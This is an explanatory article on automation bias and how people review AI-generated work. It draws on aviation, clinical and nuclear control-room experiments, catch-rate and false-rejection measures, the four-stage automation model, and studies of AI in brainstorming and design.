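# Human Review of AI-Generated Work and Automation Bias in Knowledge Work

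## What automation bias is and how over-reliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s, and later researchers found it in hospitals, control rooms and work done with AI. It matters in knowledge work (analysis, writing, programming and other jobs whose product is information) because the usual protection against AI mistakes is a human reviewer. For example, an employee reads an AI-drafted report before anyone acts on it. This review helps only if the employee finds the mistakes, and in many experiments people in that position did not.

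### Terms

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, while under-reliance means rejecting or redoing output that is right. A lawyer who leaves an invented court case in a brief has over-relied, and one who throws out an accurate summary and writes another has under-relied. Both terms describe an outcome, whatever its cause. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) worried that "over-reliance" seems to imply a particular cause. They thought the term reflected a misunderstanding of why people make these errors, which leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures that do not address all the causes. The worry is reasonable, because a reviewer who trusts the system too much and a reviewer who has no access to the sources may approve the same wrong figure.

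A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated system. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose an analyst asks an AI system to summarise a company's filings. If the summary gives the wrong revenue and the analyst copies it into a valuation, that is a commission error. If the summary leaves out a pending lawsuit and the analyst never learns of it, that is an omission error, and the summary contains no false sentence for the analyst to catch.

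Complacency, a closely related idea from the study of people who supervise machines, means that an operator monitors a process too little because the automation usually runs it well. Automation bias concerns how people reach a decision when a system has suggested one, though in practice the two overlap a good deal.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The term "automation bias" goes back to 1996 work by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Some of the early evidence came from professional pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the engine alert system gave a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded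 the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but almost all of them shut down the engine in response to the warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

That result doesn't show whether the pilots would have made similar mistakes without the alert system. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people working with and without an automated aid. Skitka's *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, gives the fullest account of the set-up. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Map points and gauge readings together made up 100 events. Half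 the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events and give faulty instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong prompt for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The scoring was lenient because any button press counted as noticing the event, but it was equally lenient for both groups, so the comparison still holds. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%) with a correct gauge or map in front of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none.

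In the questionnaire, the students guessed on average that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct directives, so too much trust in the aid does not explain their errors very well. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation among 39 students who reported the feeling afterward, so it only hints at the cause.

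In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), they argued that complacency and automation bias both come from how people allocate limited attention, and that people skip independent checks most when their cognitive load is high. A 2011 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation bias*, focused on healthcare and included 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved. Most of the research found that computer support improved performance overall, but much of it overlooked the new errors that the support introduced. The size of the bias varied with the user's experience, cognitive style, trust and confidence, and with workload, task complexity and time pressure.

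Goddard's thesis, a longer account of the review, pools four healthcare experiments in which clinicians worked from faulty computer output, three on electrocardiogram readings and one on medication orders. With the faulty output, 231 of 427 decisions were wrong (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The faulty output led to more errors, but more than three quarters of the errors in the assisted group would have been expected anyway because the cases were hard. Someone who agrees with a wrong answer may therefore have reached it independently.

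Goddard regards the "negative consultation" as the clearest measure of automation bias. A person answers, sees the advice, and answers again; a negative consultation is a change from a right answer to a wrong one. Few studies in Goddard's review set out to count these changes, and those that reported them often did so incidentally and without a control. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found the wider literature fragmented, with few studies testing the bias statistically against a control condition.

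### Evidence with AI

None of the studies in these two reviews concerned generative AI. Goddard's literature search ended in January 2010, and the systems it covered, such as cockpit aids, electrocardiogram readers and programs that mark suspicious spots on scans, each did one job and gave short outputs. How far the findings apply to generative AI has to be tested.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue that automation bias persists with newer tools and that evidence from generative AI has been accumulating. Their examples include AI-assisted medical diagnosis, an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, and a study in which people wrote with a chatbot and both their text and their own opinions moved toward the opinions it suggested. They add that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability,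 and that there is little research on people who use these systems over long periods.

Experience does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these results show how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not the error rates of any working hospital system.

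### Three routes to a commission error

A person can accept a wrong recommendation in at least three ways, which Manzey and colleagues distinguish. The person may skip cross-checking or check only part of what is needed. They may check, find contrary evidence, and discount it. Or they may look at the contrary evidence without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing".

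Not checking other information and discounting it after checking are easy to confuse because the recorded action is the same. Skitka tried to separate them with three written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined a pilot whose computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students learned how reliable each source was (50%, 80% or 90%, in every combination) and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale where +1 means always siding with the computer and −1 always with the gauges, the average was 0.01. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant gave −0.01 and 0.04. When both sources were equally visible, students on average had no preference for the computer, though individuals leaned one way or the other. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and then overruling them.

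Manzey and colleagues later found a similar pattern in two studies in which volunteers supervised a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it in one study and 75% in the other. Those who accepted it had generally not verified it properly, and only a minority had checked everything they needed to. The scenario studies provide no evidence about people looking at information without taking it in, because the students had to pass a comprehension test on both sources before they chose.

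Taken literally, Bengio and colleagues' definition, over-reliance on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", describes only one of the three routes, and on this evidence probably not the most common. Making the evidence easier to reach helps if reviewers are not checking it, but makes no difference if they are discounting what they find. The distinction also matters to anyone judging whether a review was real. A log showing that the reviewer opened every source document rules out the crudest failure to check, but the reviewer may still have looked at the right page without registering the number on it.

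### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Two rates measure what a reviewer contributes. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects or corrects, and a low rate means over-reliance. The false rejection rate is the share of the AI's correct output that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes, and a high rate means under-reliance.

Many evaluations instead report overall accuracy, the share of items on which the person ends up right. This measure can rank a reviewer who provides no oversight above one who does. If an AI system makes 100 statements and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all is right on 90. A second reviewer who catches 6 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects 8 of the 90 correct statements is right on 88 (82 correct statements and 6 wrong ones). The first reviewer has higher overall accuracy but a catch rate of zero, while the second has a catch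 rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of about 9%.

The example does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. Write *e* for the share of statements that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false rejection rate. Then

accuracy = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*)

and a reviewer beats blanket acceptance only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With one statement in ten wrong, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false rejection rate. With one in a hundred wrong, it has to be more than 99 times as large. So the better the AI system gets, the more this measure favours the reviewer who does nothing.

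Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, although mistakes are rarely equally bad. The second reviewer misses 4 errors, compared with 10 for the first, but wrongly rejects 8 more correct statements. If missing an error does more than one and a third times as much harm as rejecting a correct statement, the second reviewer is better. The ratio is surely far higher for a wrong drug dose or a wrong figure in a contract, but it may not be for the wording of an internal memo.

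In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and students without it to 83.68, so the aid helped overall. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the aided group scored 83.03 and the unaided group 71.85. Subtracting these scores from the totals gives about 5.6 for the aided group and 11.8 for the unaided group on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aided group therefore gave roughly eleven more correct responses when the aid was right and six fewer when it failed. Aided students responded correctly to nearly half of the events the aid got wrong, but erred on about 6% of those it got right. These two effects almost cancelled out, so their total was close to the 88 the aid would have scored alone.

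The catch rate should also be reported with the false rejection rate, the share of correct work that a reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, and one who rejects at random half the time has a rate of 50% on both measures without distinguishing correct work from incorrect. The catch rate is also imprecise when the sample is small. If a reviewer catches six of ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%. Calculating the rate also requires knowing how many errors there were, and nobody knows that in ordinary work.

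### When the output is fluent text

In the cockpit experiment, the aid gave one instruction at a time, about one event, and participants could check it against a gauge on the same screen. A ten-page report from a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) may contain a hundred claims, and ordinary prose has no alarm or confidence reading to mark the doubtful ones. A false sentence is usually as well written as the true one next to it, and the evidence against it may be in a separate document the reviewer has to find.

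Okumura points to two further differences. Language models supply fluent explanations with their advice, which makes the advice more credible, and they write in the same voice about every subject, including those the user cannot check. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea that fluency worsens automation bias as a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. The nearest evidence is about confidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, their confidence rose and the work felt easier, even in cases where a correct answer had turned into an incorrect one. The study shows that confidence is a poor guide to whether a review went well, but it does not isolate the effect of fluent writing.

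The difficulty of checking has better support as a cause. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. The prevailing view had been that the bias arises when people do several tasks at once. If Lyell and Coiera are right, relieving reviewers of other work will not be enough to prevent the bias when each claim takes ten minutes to trace.

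Review is also harder to measure when the work is a whole document. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching all ten errors in a 100-claim report is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Some claims are judgement calls, where the evidence allows more than one defensible answer, and rejecting one can't be counted as a catch or a false alarm until people agree on a standard. Counting right and wrong statements also leaves out omissions. A reviewer can judge every sentence in a summary correctly and still miss the most important thing about it, such as a lawsuit it doesn't mention.

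## Dividing AI-assisted work into stages

A reviewer who first sees a report when it is finished has to find all its errors and omissions at once. The alternative is to divide the work into stages, assign some to AI and others to people, and have a person review each result before the next stage begins. Whether this protects human judgement depends on where the work is divided. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, where designers have faced the same question for decades.

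### The four-stage model

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model splits a task into four stages:

- Information acquisition: finding and filtering the relevant information.
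- Information analysis: combining it into an assessment of the situation.
- Action selection: choosing what to do.
- Action implementation: doing it.

In a hospital, one system might alert staff to abnormal symptoms, another might combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, a third might recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump might deliver the drug. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, so a doctor can choose the treatment after a fully automated diagnosis. When choosing an action, a system with little automation offers the person several options. A more automated system picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and a fully automated system decides alone.

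*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four components to plan AI's part in knowledge work. Suppose a purchasing manager has to brief the director on whether to renew the company's contract with a packaging supplier, which ends in four months.

| Stage | In the contract briefing | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
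|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting invoices, delivery records and rival quotes | AI searches the folders the manager names | AI decides what to look for and what to leave out |
| Information analysis | Working out what the supplier costs and how reliable it is | AI calculates the figures the manager asks for | AI writes the whole assessment |
| Action selection | Choosing whether to renew, renegotiate or switch | AI lists the options | AI recommends one, or chooses unless the manager objects |
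| Action implementation | Signing, or giving notice | AI drafts a letter for the manager to send | AI sends the letter |

Office teams are more likely to divide such a job into ideas, drafting and analysis, checking, and action. The two lists match only partly. Action corresponds to action implementation. Drafting and analysis covers information acquisition and information analysis, and often extends into action selection because briefings tend to end with a recommendation. The model has no separate stage for ideas. Thinking of an option, such as splitting the order between two suppliers, is part of action selection, but it has to happen early because the options determine which facts are worth collecting. A team that hasn't thought of splitting the order won't ask whether the supplier would accept half the volume.

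The model has no checking stage either. Control-room operators check continuously while the automation runs. In office work, checking has become a separate stage, usually after the draft is complete. It ends in a decision about the draft, which is easy to confuse with the decision about the contract. A manager who approves the briefing as accurate has not yet decided to renew the contract. If the director then follows the recommendation because the manager approved the briefing, neither of them has decided whether to renew.

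The mapping fails most seriously when one request covers several stages. Suppose the manager asks an AI system to draft a two-page briefing on the renewal. The system reads 200 delivery records, mentions six, describes the late deliveries as isolated, and recommends renewing for three years. The team's plan lists this as drafting, one of four stages. In the model's terms, the AI has done the acquisition, analysis and action selection, all at a high level of automation, and the manager has seen none of the intermediate results. The manager can check the six deliveries against the records and find every one correct, but the briefing omits the other 194 and doesn't show whether the system based its recommendation on the facts or picked the facts to fit it.

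A selection of facts can favour one answer without stating it, so deleting the last paragraph does not solve the problem. Researchers have tested this risk by giving analysts an AI agent with a hidden bias.

The stages are even harder to separate in a conversation. Irons and colleagues distinguish "augmentation", in which AI supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides, from "collaboration", in which the person and the AI go back and forth, each round building on the last. After ten rounds of revision, the manager may not be able to say who chose the facts or when the recommendation first appeared.

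### Degree of automation

A system can automate more of a task by covering a later stage or by covering a stage more fully. Researchers combine the two as the degree of automation, which ranks systems without measuring how much more one automates than another. Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. For example, one AI system might gather and analyse all the evidence for the contract but recommend nothing, while another might suggest a decision from facts the manager collected. The first covers its stages more fully and the second covers a later stage, and there is no agreed way to decide which automates more of the task.

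Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the system works and worsen it when the system fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that three of them published with a colleague in 2014 to test this. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

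Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They also ranked the same conditions by each outcome, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order), and averaged it across experiments.

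As the degree of automation increased, routine performance rose (average tau of +0.509 across 16 experiments), but performance after a return to manual work fell (−0.337, nine experiments). Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in the system and what is likely to happen next, also fell (−0.294, eleven experiments).

The benefit is much better established than the costs. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values for manual performance and situation awareness to about 0.06 and 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for situation awareness were also mixed, with a decrease in five experiments, an increase in two and no relation in four.

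Both measures are an imperfect fit for someone organising AI review. "Return to manual" means the aid has broken down completely and the person has to do the task alone, like an analyst whose AI system goes offline in the week of a deadline. An AI system that keeps running but makes a mistake is a different problem. The researchers counted commission and omission errors under situation awareness, along with direct tests of what people knew, so the −0.294 combines people's understanding with their tendency to follow bad advice.

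The most relevant finding for dividing work came from six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation chooses what to do for them. They reasoned that people stay aware of the situation by working out a response themselves. They advised keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. A presentation hosted by NASA makes the same division, reducing the four stages to "what's going on" and "what do we do?"

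The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual work, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, performance dropped only after students used an aid that carried out the actions itself. Students whose aid recommended actions did about as well afterwards as those whose aid gave only a diagnosis, so that experiment does not support placing the boundary at the recommendation stage.

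### Wrong information and wrong recommendations

Some evidence on aids that give wrong output, rather than breaking down, comes from aviation. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate display of either kind did worse than pilots with none. The harm was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots mostly followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays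 may be the better choice in high-risk fields unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Manzey and colleagues report that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in simulated command-and-control decisions. Rovira's team compared an aid that supplied information with three that gave different levels of help with the decision. Every aid improved performance when it was right. Wrong recommendations made people less accurate than they were without an aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid named a single best decision.

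The contract case suggests why. If the AI system wrongly reports that 30% of deliveries were late, the manager still has to weigh that against the price, the alternatives and the company's own dealings with the supplier, and may notice that the figure can't be right. If the system wrongly recommends switching suppliers, the manager can accept the recommendation without weighing these things. Pilots still did worse with the status display than with no display, so limiting AI to providing information reduces the harm from its errors but doesn't remove it.

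One experiment, published by Lorenz and colleagues in 2002 and also described by Manzey and colleagues, pointed the other way. It compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with a more automated one that carried out the actions itself unless the operator vetoed them. People with the more automated aid spent longer cross-checking its diagnoses and did better when it later failed completely. However, that aid always allowed a fixed interval for the veto, so people may have checked more because they had time.

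### The same wrong diagnosis at three degrees of automation

Manzey and colleagues expected a higher degree of automation to produce more commission errors, but it did not. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Fourteen worked without an aid, and three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The aid only diagnosed faults for one group, also listed the necessary actions for another, and for the last listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed. The students had trained on the system and passed a test on its faults, and the experimenters had warned those with an aid to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

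The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 students who received only diagnoses, 7 of the 14 who also received recommended actions, and 5 of the 14 whose aid carried out the actions. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a sizeable effect of the degree of automation. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the 50% and 35.7% rates runs from about 50 points in the observed direction to 22 points in the opposite direction. The comparison with unaided work is firmer, since 18 of the 42 students with an aid got the fault wrong, compared with one of the 14 without. Limiting the aid to a diagnosis gave no visible protection against these errors.

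This is compatible with the results from the pilots. All three of Manzey's aids gave the same wrong diagnosis and differed only in what they did next. The researchers counted an error when a student followed that diagnosis. The diagnosis also largely settled the action, because the students had to order the repair that matched the fault. Withholding a recommendation protects a person's judgement only if the analysis leaves something to judge. For example, a manager who is told that the packaging supplier is about to go bankrupt, and believes it, hardly needs a recommendation, even though the statement is only information.

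The degree of automation did affect how students checked. All three aided groups received the same diagnoses, but students with the most automated aid settled on one in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups. They also skipped more of the checks on the hardest faults, which required testing the system's response as well as reading its gauges.

However, skipped checks explained only some of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it, but they spent less time on each one than the students who caught the mistake. Incomplete checking explained more of the errors in the group's earlier studies.

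The second experiment gave 88 students only the most automated aid. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.5%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses before the final one made no significant difference.

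In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted the full two hours, even as trust in the aid slowly recovered. Two hours is too short to tell whether one bad experience would keep someone careful for months.

The researchers stopped the simulation after the final diagnosis and questioned the students. Of the 11 who had followed the diagnosis, six had not checked everything they needed to. Four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway.

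### Do the results apply to complex work?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such experiments predict much about complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they noted that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants who were not students. In two of these, one with air traffic controllers and one with military personnel, the degree of automation had no effect on any outcome in the comparison. In a third, military personnel working outside their specialism did worse in routine conditions when they had more automation. Only the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment showed the expected benefit in routine conditions.

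Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection is that real work may not have levels. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they revisited a 1998 study in which experts had classified six realistic nuclear scenarios by level of automation. They tried to confirm the classifications from records of how often and how long each automatic device had operated, but found they could justify almost any classification, depending on the calculation. They also cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written policies around fixed levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine features such as the autopilot and autothrottle in ways that don't fit a single scale. An AI briefing that has been through ten rounds of conversation is at least as hard to assign to a level.

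Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, who had helped develop the levels approach. By their account, Kaber accepts that the experiments conflict and that existing models may not describe what operators in complex systems do. Kaber proposes a more detailed set of levels, based on how people actually respond to each one. Kaber also argues that levels are useful to designers and should not be discarded before there is a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning think 65 years of imprecise predictions suggest that the concept is faulty and that more detail will not fix it.

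Kaber's argument is stronger if levels of automation are only a starting point, which is roughly how Kaber has since used them. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, recommends using levels early in a design to list feasible ways of dividing the work and predict their results. Designers would then add other methods, such as analysing the demands of the work, testing prototypes and watching how people adapt to the system in use. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends the approach, arguing that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others can address some concerns about its use in design. Thomas Sheridan, who helped create the four-stage model, was less hopeful. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*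 quotes Sheridan's view that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The crews carried out procedures with different degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed.

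Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a failure in the plant, not in the computer support. A valve did not close, but the support kept working, and a working aid should help people deal with a broken valve. This is a serious objection because the trade-off concerns failures of the aid. They also pointed out that in the awareness test operators were asked which readings were important, not what the readings were; that the study did not measure routine performance; and that it may have had too few crews to detect an effect. The operators had reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased. Even so, Wickens and colleagues agreed that the 2014 meta-analysis had lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they called its relevance to such work "an open issue".

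The argument then moved to what counts as a failure. In many laboratory studies, the aid fails at random and participants cannot learn when to expect a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson found more complicated causes in aviation accidents, such as a faulty sensor feeding bad data to a system that then behaved as designed. They noted that none of the fifteen commentaries on their work defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic. A briefing can go wrong in the same way if the AI system works from an expired version of the contract. The reasoning may be sound, so a reviewer who checks only the reasoning will approve the briefing.

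### Choosing where to divide the work

None of these experiments involved a language model writing a report, so their error rates do not apply to the contract briefing. The experiments are more useful for deciding which stages to give to AI, where a person must commit to a view, and what should pass from one stage to the next.

Irons and colleagues conclude from earlier research that automating acquisition, analysis and implementation generally brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating decisions. They also report arguments for keeping people involved when a task is uncertain or depends on experts' unwritten knowledge, and for giving people control over decisions they will have to answer for. Automating acquisition is probably riskier than their conclusion suggests. A pilot's instruments are fixed in advance, but deciding which facts matter to a contract renewal is partly a matter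 of judgement. The manager could list the questions and records to cover and leave the searching to AI. Automating implementation also needs care when the action is hard to undo, as giving notice to a supplier may be.

A person can read the AI's work at a checkpoint without forming a view of it. The manager has to judge some questions that the records can't settle, such as how many late deliveries a 4% discount is worth. A manager who reads the AI's answer first may have no independent opinion to compare it with. Before the analysis starts, the manager could write down what would justify switching, and then record a provisional decision after reading the facts but before seeing any recommendation. This takes time and would be excessive for a stationery order. The team also has to agree whether the manager or the director is making the decision, so that neither assumes the other has made it.

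What passes between stages limits what the next person can catch. Suppose that a reviewer looks only at the material handed over. Let *q* be the share of the AI's errors for which that material contains contrary evidence, and let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate on those errors. Then

overall catch rate = *q* × *c*

If the material contains contrary evidence for half of the errors (*q* = 50%) and the reviewer catches 80% of those (*c* = 80%), the overall catch rate is 40%. Even a reviewer who caught all of those would reach only 50%. Giving the reviewer more evidence raises *q* but may lower *c*, because the reviewer has more to read and, like Manzey's students, may look at the decisive figure without taking it in. One possible response is to split the checking into subtasks. For the contract, the AI system could provide a monthly table of all 200 deliveries with links to the records, the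 rival quotes it found and set aside, and the questions it could not answer, without making a recommendation.

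## Generating ideas with AI

Checking the finished briefing on the packaging contract is unlikely to reveal that nobody thought of an option, such as splitting the order, because every fact in the briefing may be correct. This resembles an omission error, but nobody has a complete list of options to compare the briefing with.

The main worry is fixation, which means staying close to the first examples seen when trying to produce new ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI can worsen it. A language model tends to produce typical ideas, and its early ideas influence its later ones. People who read these ideas then recall them most easily, which makes other ideas harder to think of. The paper distinguishes fixation from similarity between the ideas of people who use the same models. A manager might get a more varied list from AI than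 from thinking alone, but still have nearly the same list as other managers who asked.

### Own ideas first or AI first

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people should think for themselves before turning to AI. They recruited 60 people online and gave each a health claim to support, for example that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Participants had to think of as many supporting arguments as they could, true or not. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after saving three ideas of their own.

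| | AI from the start | Three own ideas first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 | 0.063 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.40 | 0.007 |
| Ownership of the result (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.99 | 0.001 |
| Confidence in own creativity (1–7) | 4.63 | 5.30 | 0.018 |
| Time taken | 575 seconds | 711 seconds | about 0.12 |

(The p-value for time is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.)

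The clearest differences were in how people felt. Those who started with AI were less inclined to say that they wrote and the AI assisted, and felt less that they had authored the result. One said it was "difficult to think of something more creative than AI". The difference in the number of ideas was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The similarity result is weaker than it looks. Part of the gap is built into the design, because people who wrote three ideas before seeing any AI text could not have copied those three, which would make up more than half of an average list of 5.57. The score also depends on how many suggestions a person received. For each idea, the researchers measured its word overlap with every one of those suggestions, then took the length of the vector of overlaps, so the score isn't a percentage. An idea with an overlap of 0.3 with each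 suggestion scores 0.6 if there were four suggestions and 1.2 if there were sixteen. Someone who asked for more suggestions could therefore score higher without copying more from any of them. Word overlap can also miss an idea that someone has borrowed and rephrased, although the researchers found a similar trend with a measure based on meaning.

Qin and colleagues concluded that early use of AI may suppress divergent thinking, the search for many different solutions, but their own measure of diversity gives little support for this. The ideas on each person's list were about as different from one another in both groups (p = 0.189), and the small difference favoured people who started with AI. The experiment supports writing one's own ideas first as a way to keep a sense of authorship, and perhaps to produce more ideas. It can't show that the ideas are better, because nobody rated their quality.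 It also had no group without AI, and it tested only 60 people, using one older model and a simple task.

### Ideation and implementation

The experiments in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* give a more favourable picture of early AI use. In the first, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county. The researchers counted the 84 design students as experts. Participants spent about ten minutes on ideas and sketches and 27 minutes turning their preferred idea into a finished poster. They were randomly assigned to have an image generator for the ideas stage, the implementation stage, both or neither. Three design professionals then rated the work from each stage for novelty, relevance and complexity.

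The second experiment used the same setup with 120 working designers, a newer image generator and a real competition to advertise a farm product. The table compares people who had AI in only one stage with people who had no AI. For the implementation stage, it shows how much more the work improved between the two stages.

| Who had AI, and when | Effect on novelty (1–7 scale) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
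| All students, ideas | +1.32 | 7.6 minutes |
| Students of other subjects, implementation | +0.62 | 1.0 minute (not significant) |
| Design students, implementation | +0.24 (not significant) | 13.2 minutes |
| Professional designers, ideas | +2.71 | 12.0 minutes |
| Professional designers, implementation | +0.60 (not significant) | 14.6 minutes |

In the ideas stage, AI helped students with and without design training about equally. In implementation, it improved the work of students without design training, but design students who used it took 57% longer than those who didn't, with no clear gain in creativity. The researchers attribute this to expertise fixation, in which experts keep to methods that have worked before and struggle to fit the AI's output into them. Their evidence is that experts made more revisions with AI (professionals averaged 16.3, compared with 13.0 without it). But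 designers might also make more revisions because the image needed more correction.

AI widened the search in the sense that professionals with AI tried more ideas in the ideas stage, an average of 3.67 compared with 1.85 for those without it. Both groups usually took only one idea forward.

The large gains in the ideas stage probably overstate the benefit. An image generator turns a rough thought into a polished picture, so the raters were partly comparing finished images with sketches. Professionals who had AI only in the ideas stage led those with no AI by about 2.7 points on novelty after that stage, but they improved 1.08 points less during implementation. Their final lead was about 1.6 points, which is still substantial. However, the raters judged each design separately, so the scores don't measure how similar the posters made with AI were to each other.

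### Adding AI before the choice

Qin and colleagues recommend delaying the use of AI, while the designers gained most from having it early. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, argue that the results are compatible. Both of Qin's groups received AI suggestions before choosing among ideas, as did the designers who had AI in the ideas stage. In their view, the important difference is whether suggestions arrive before or after a team narrows its list.

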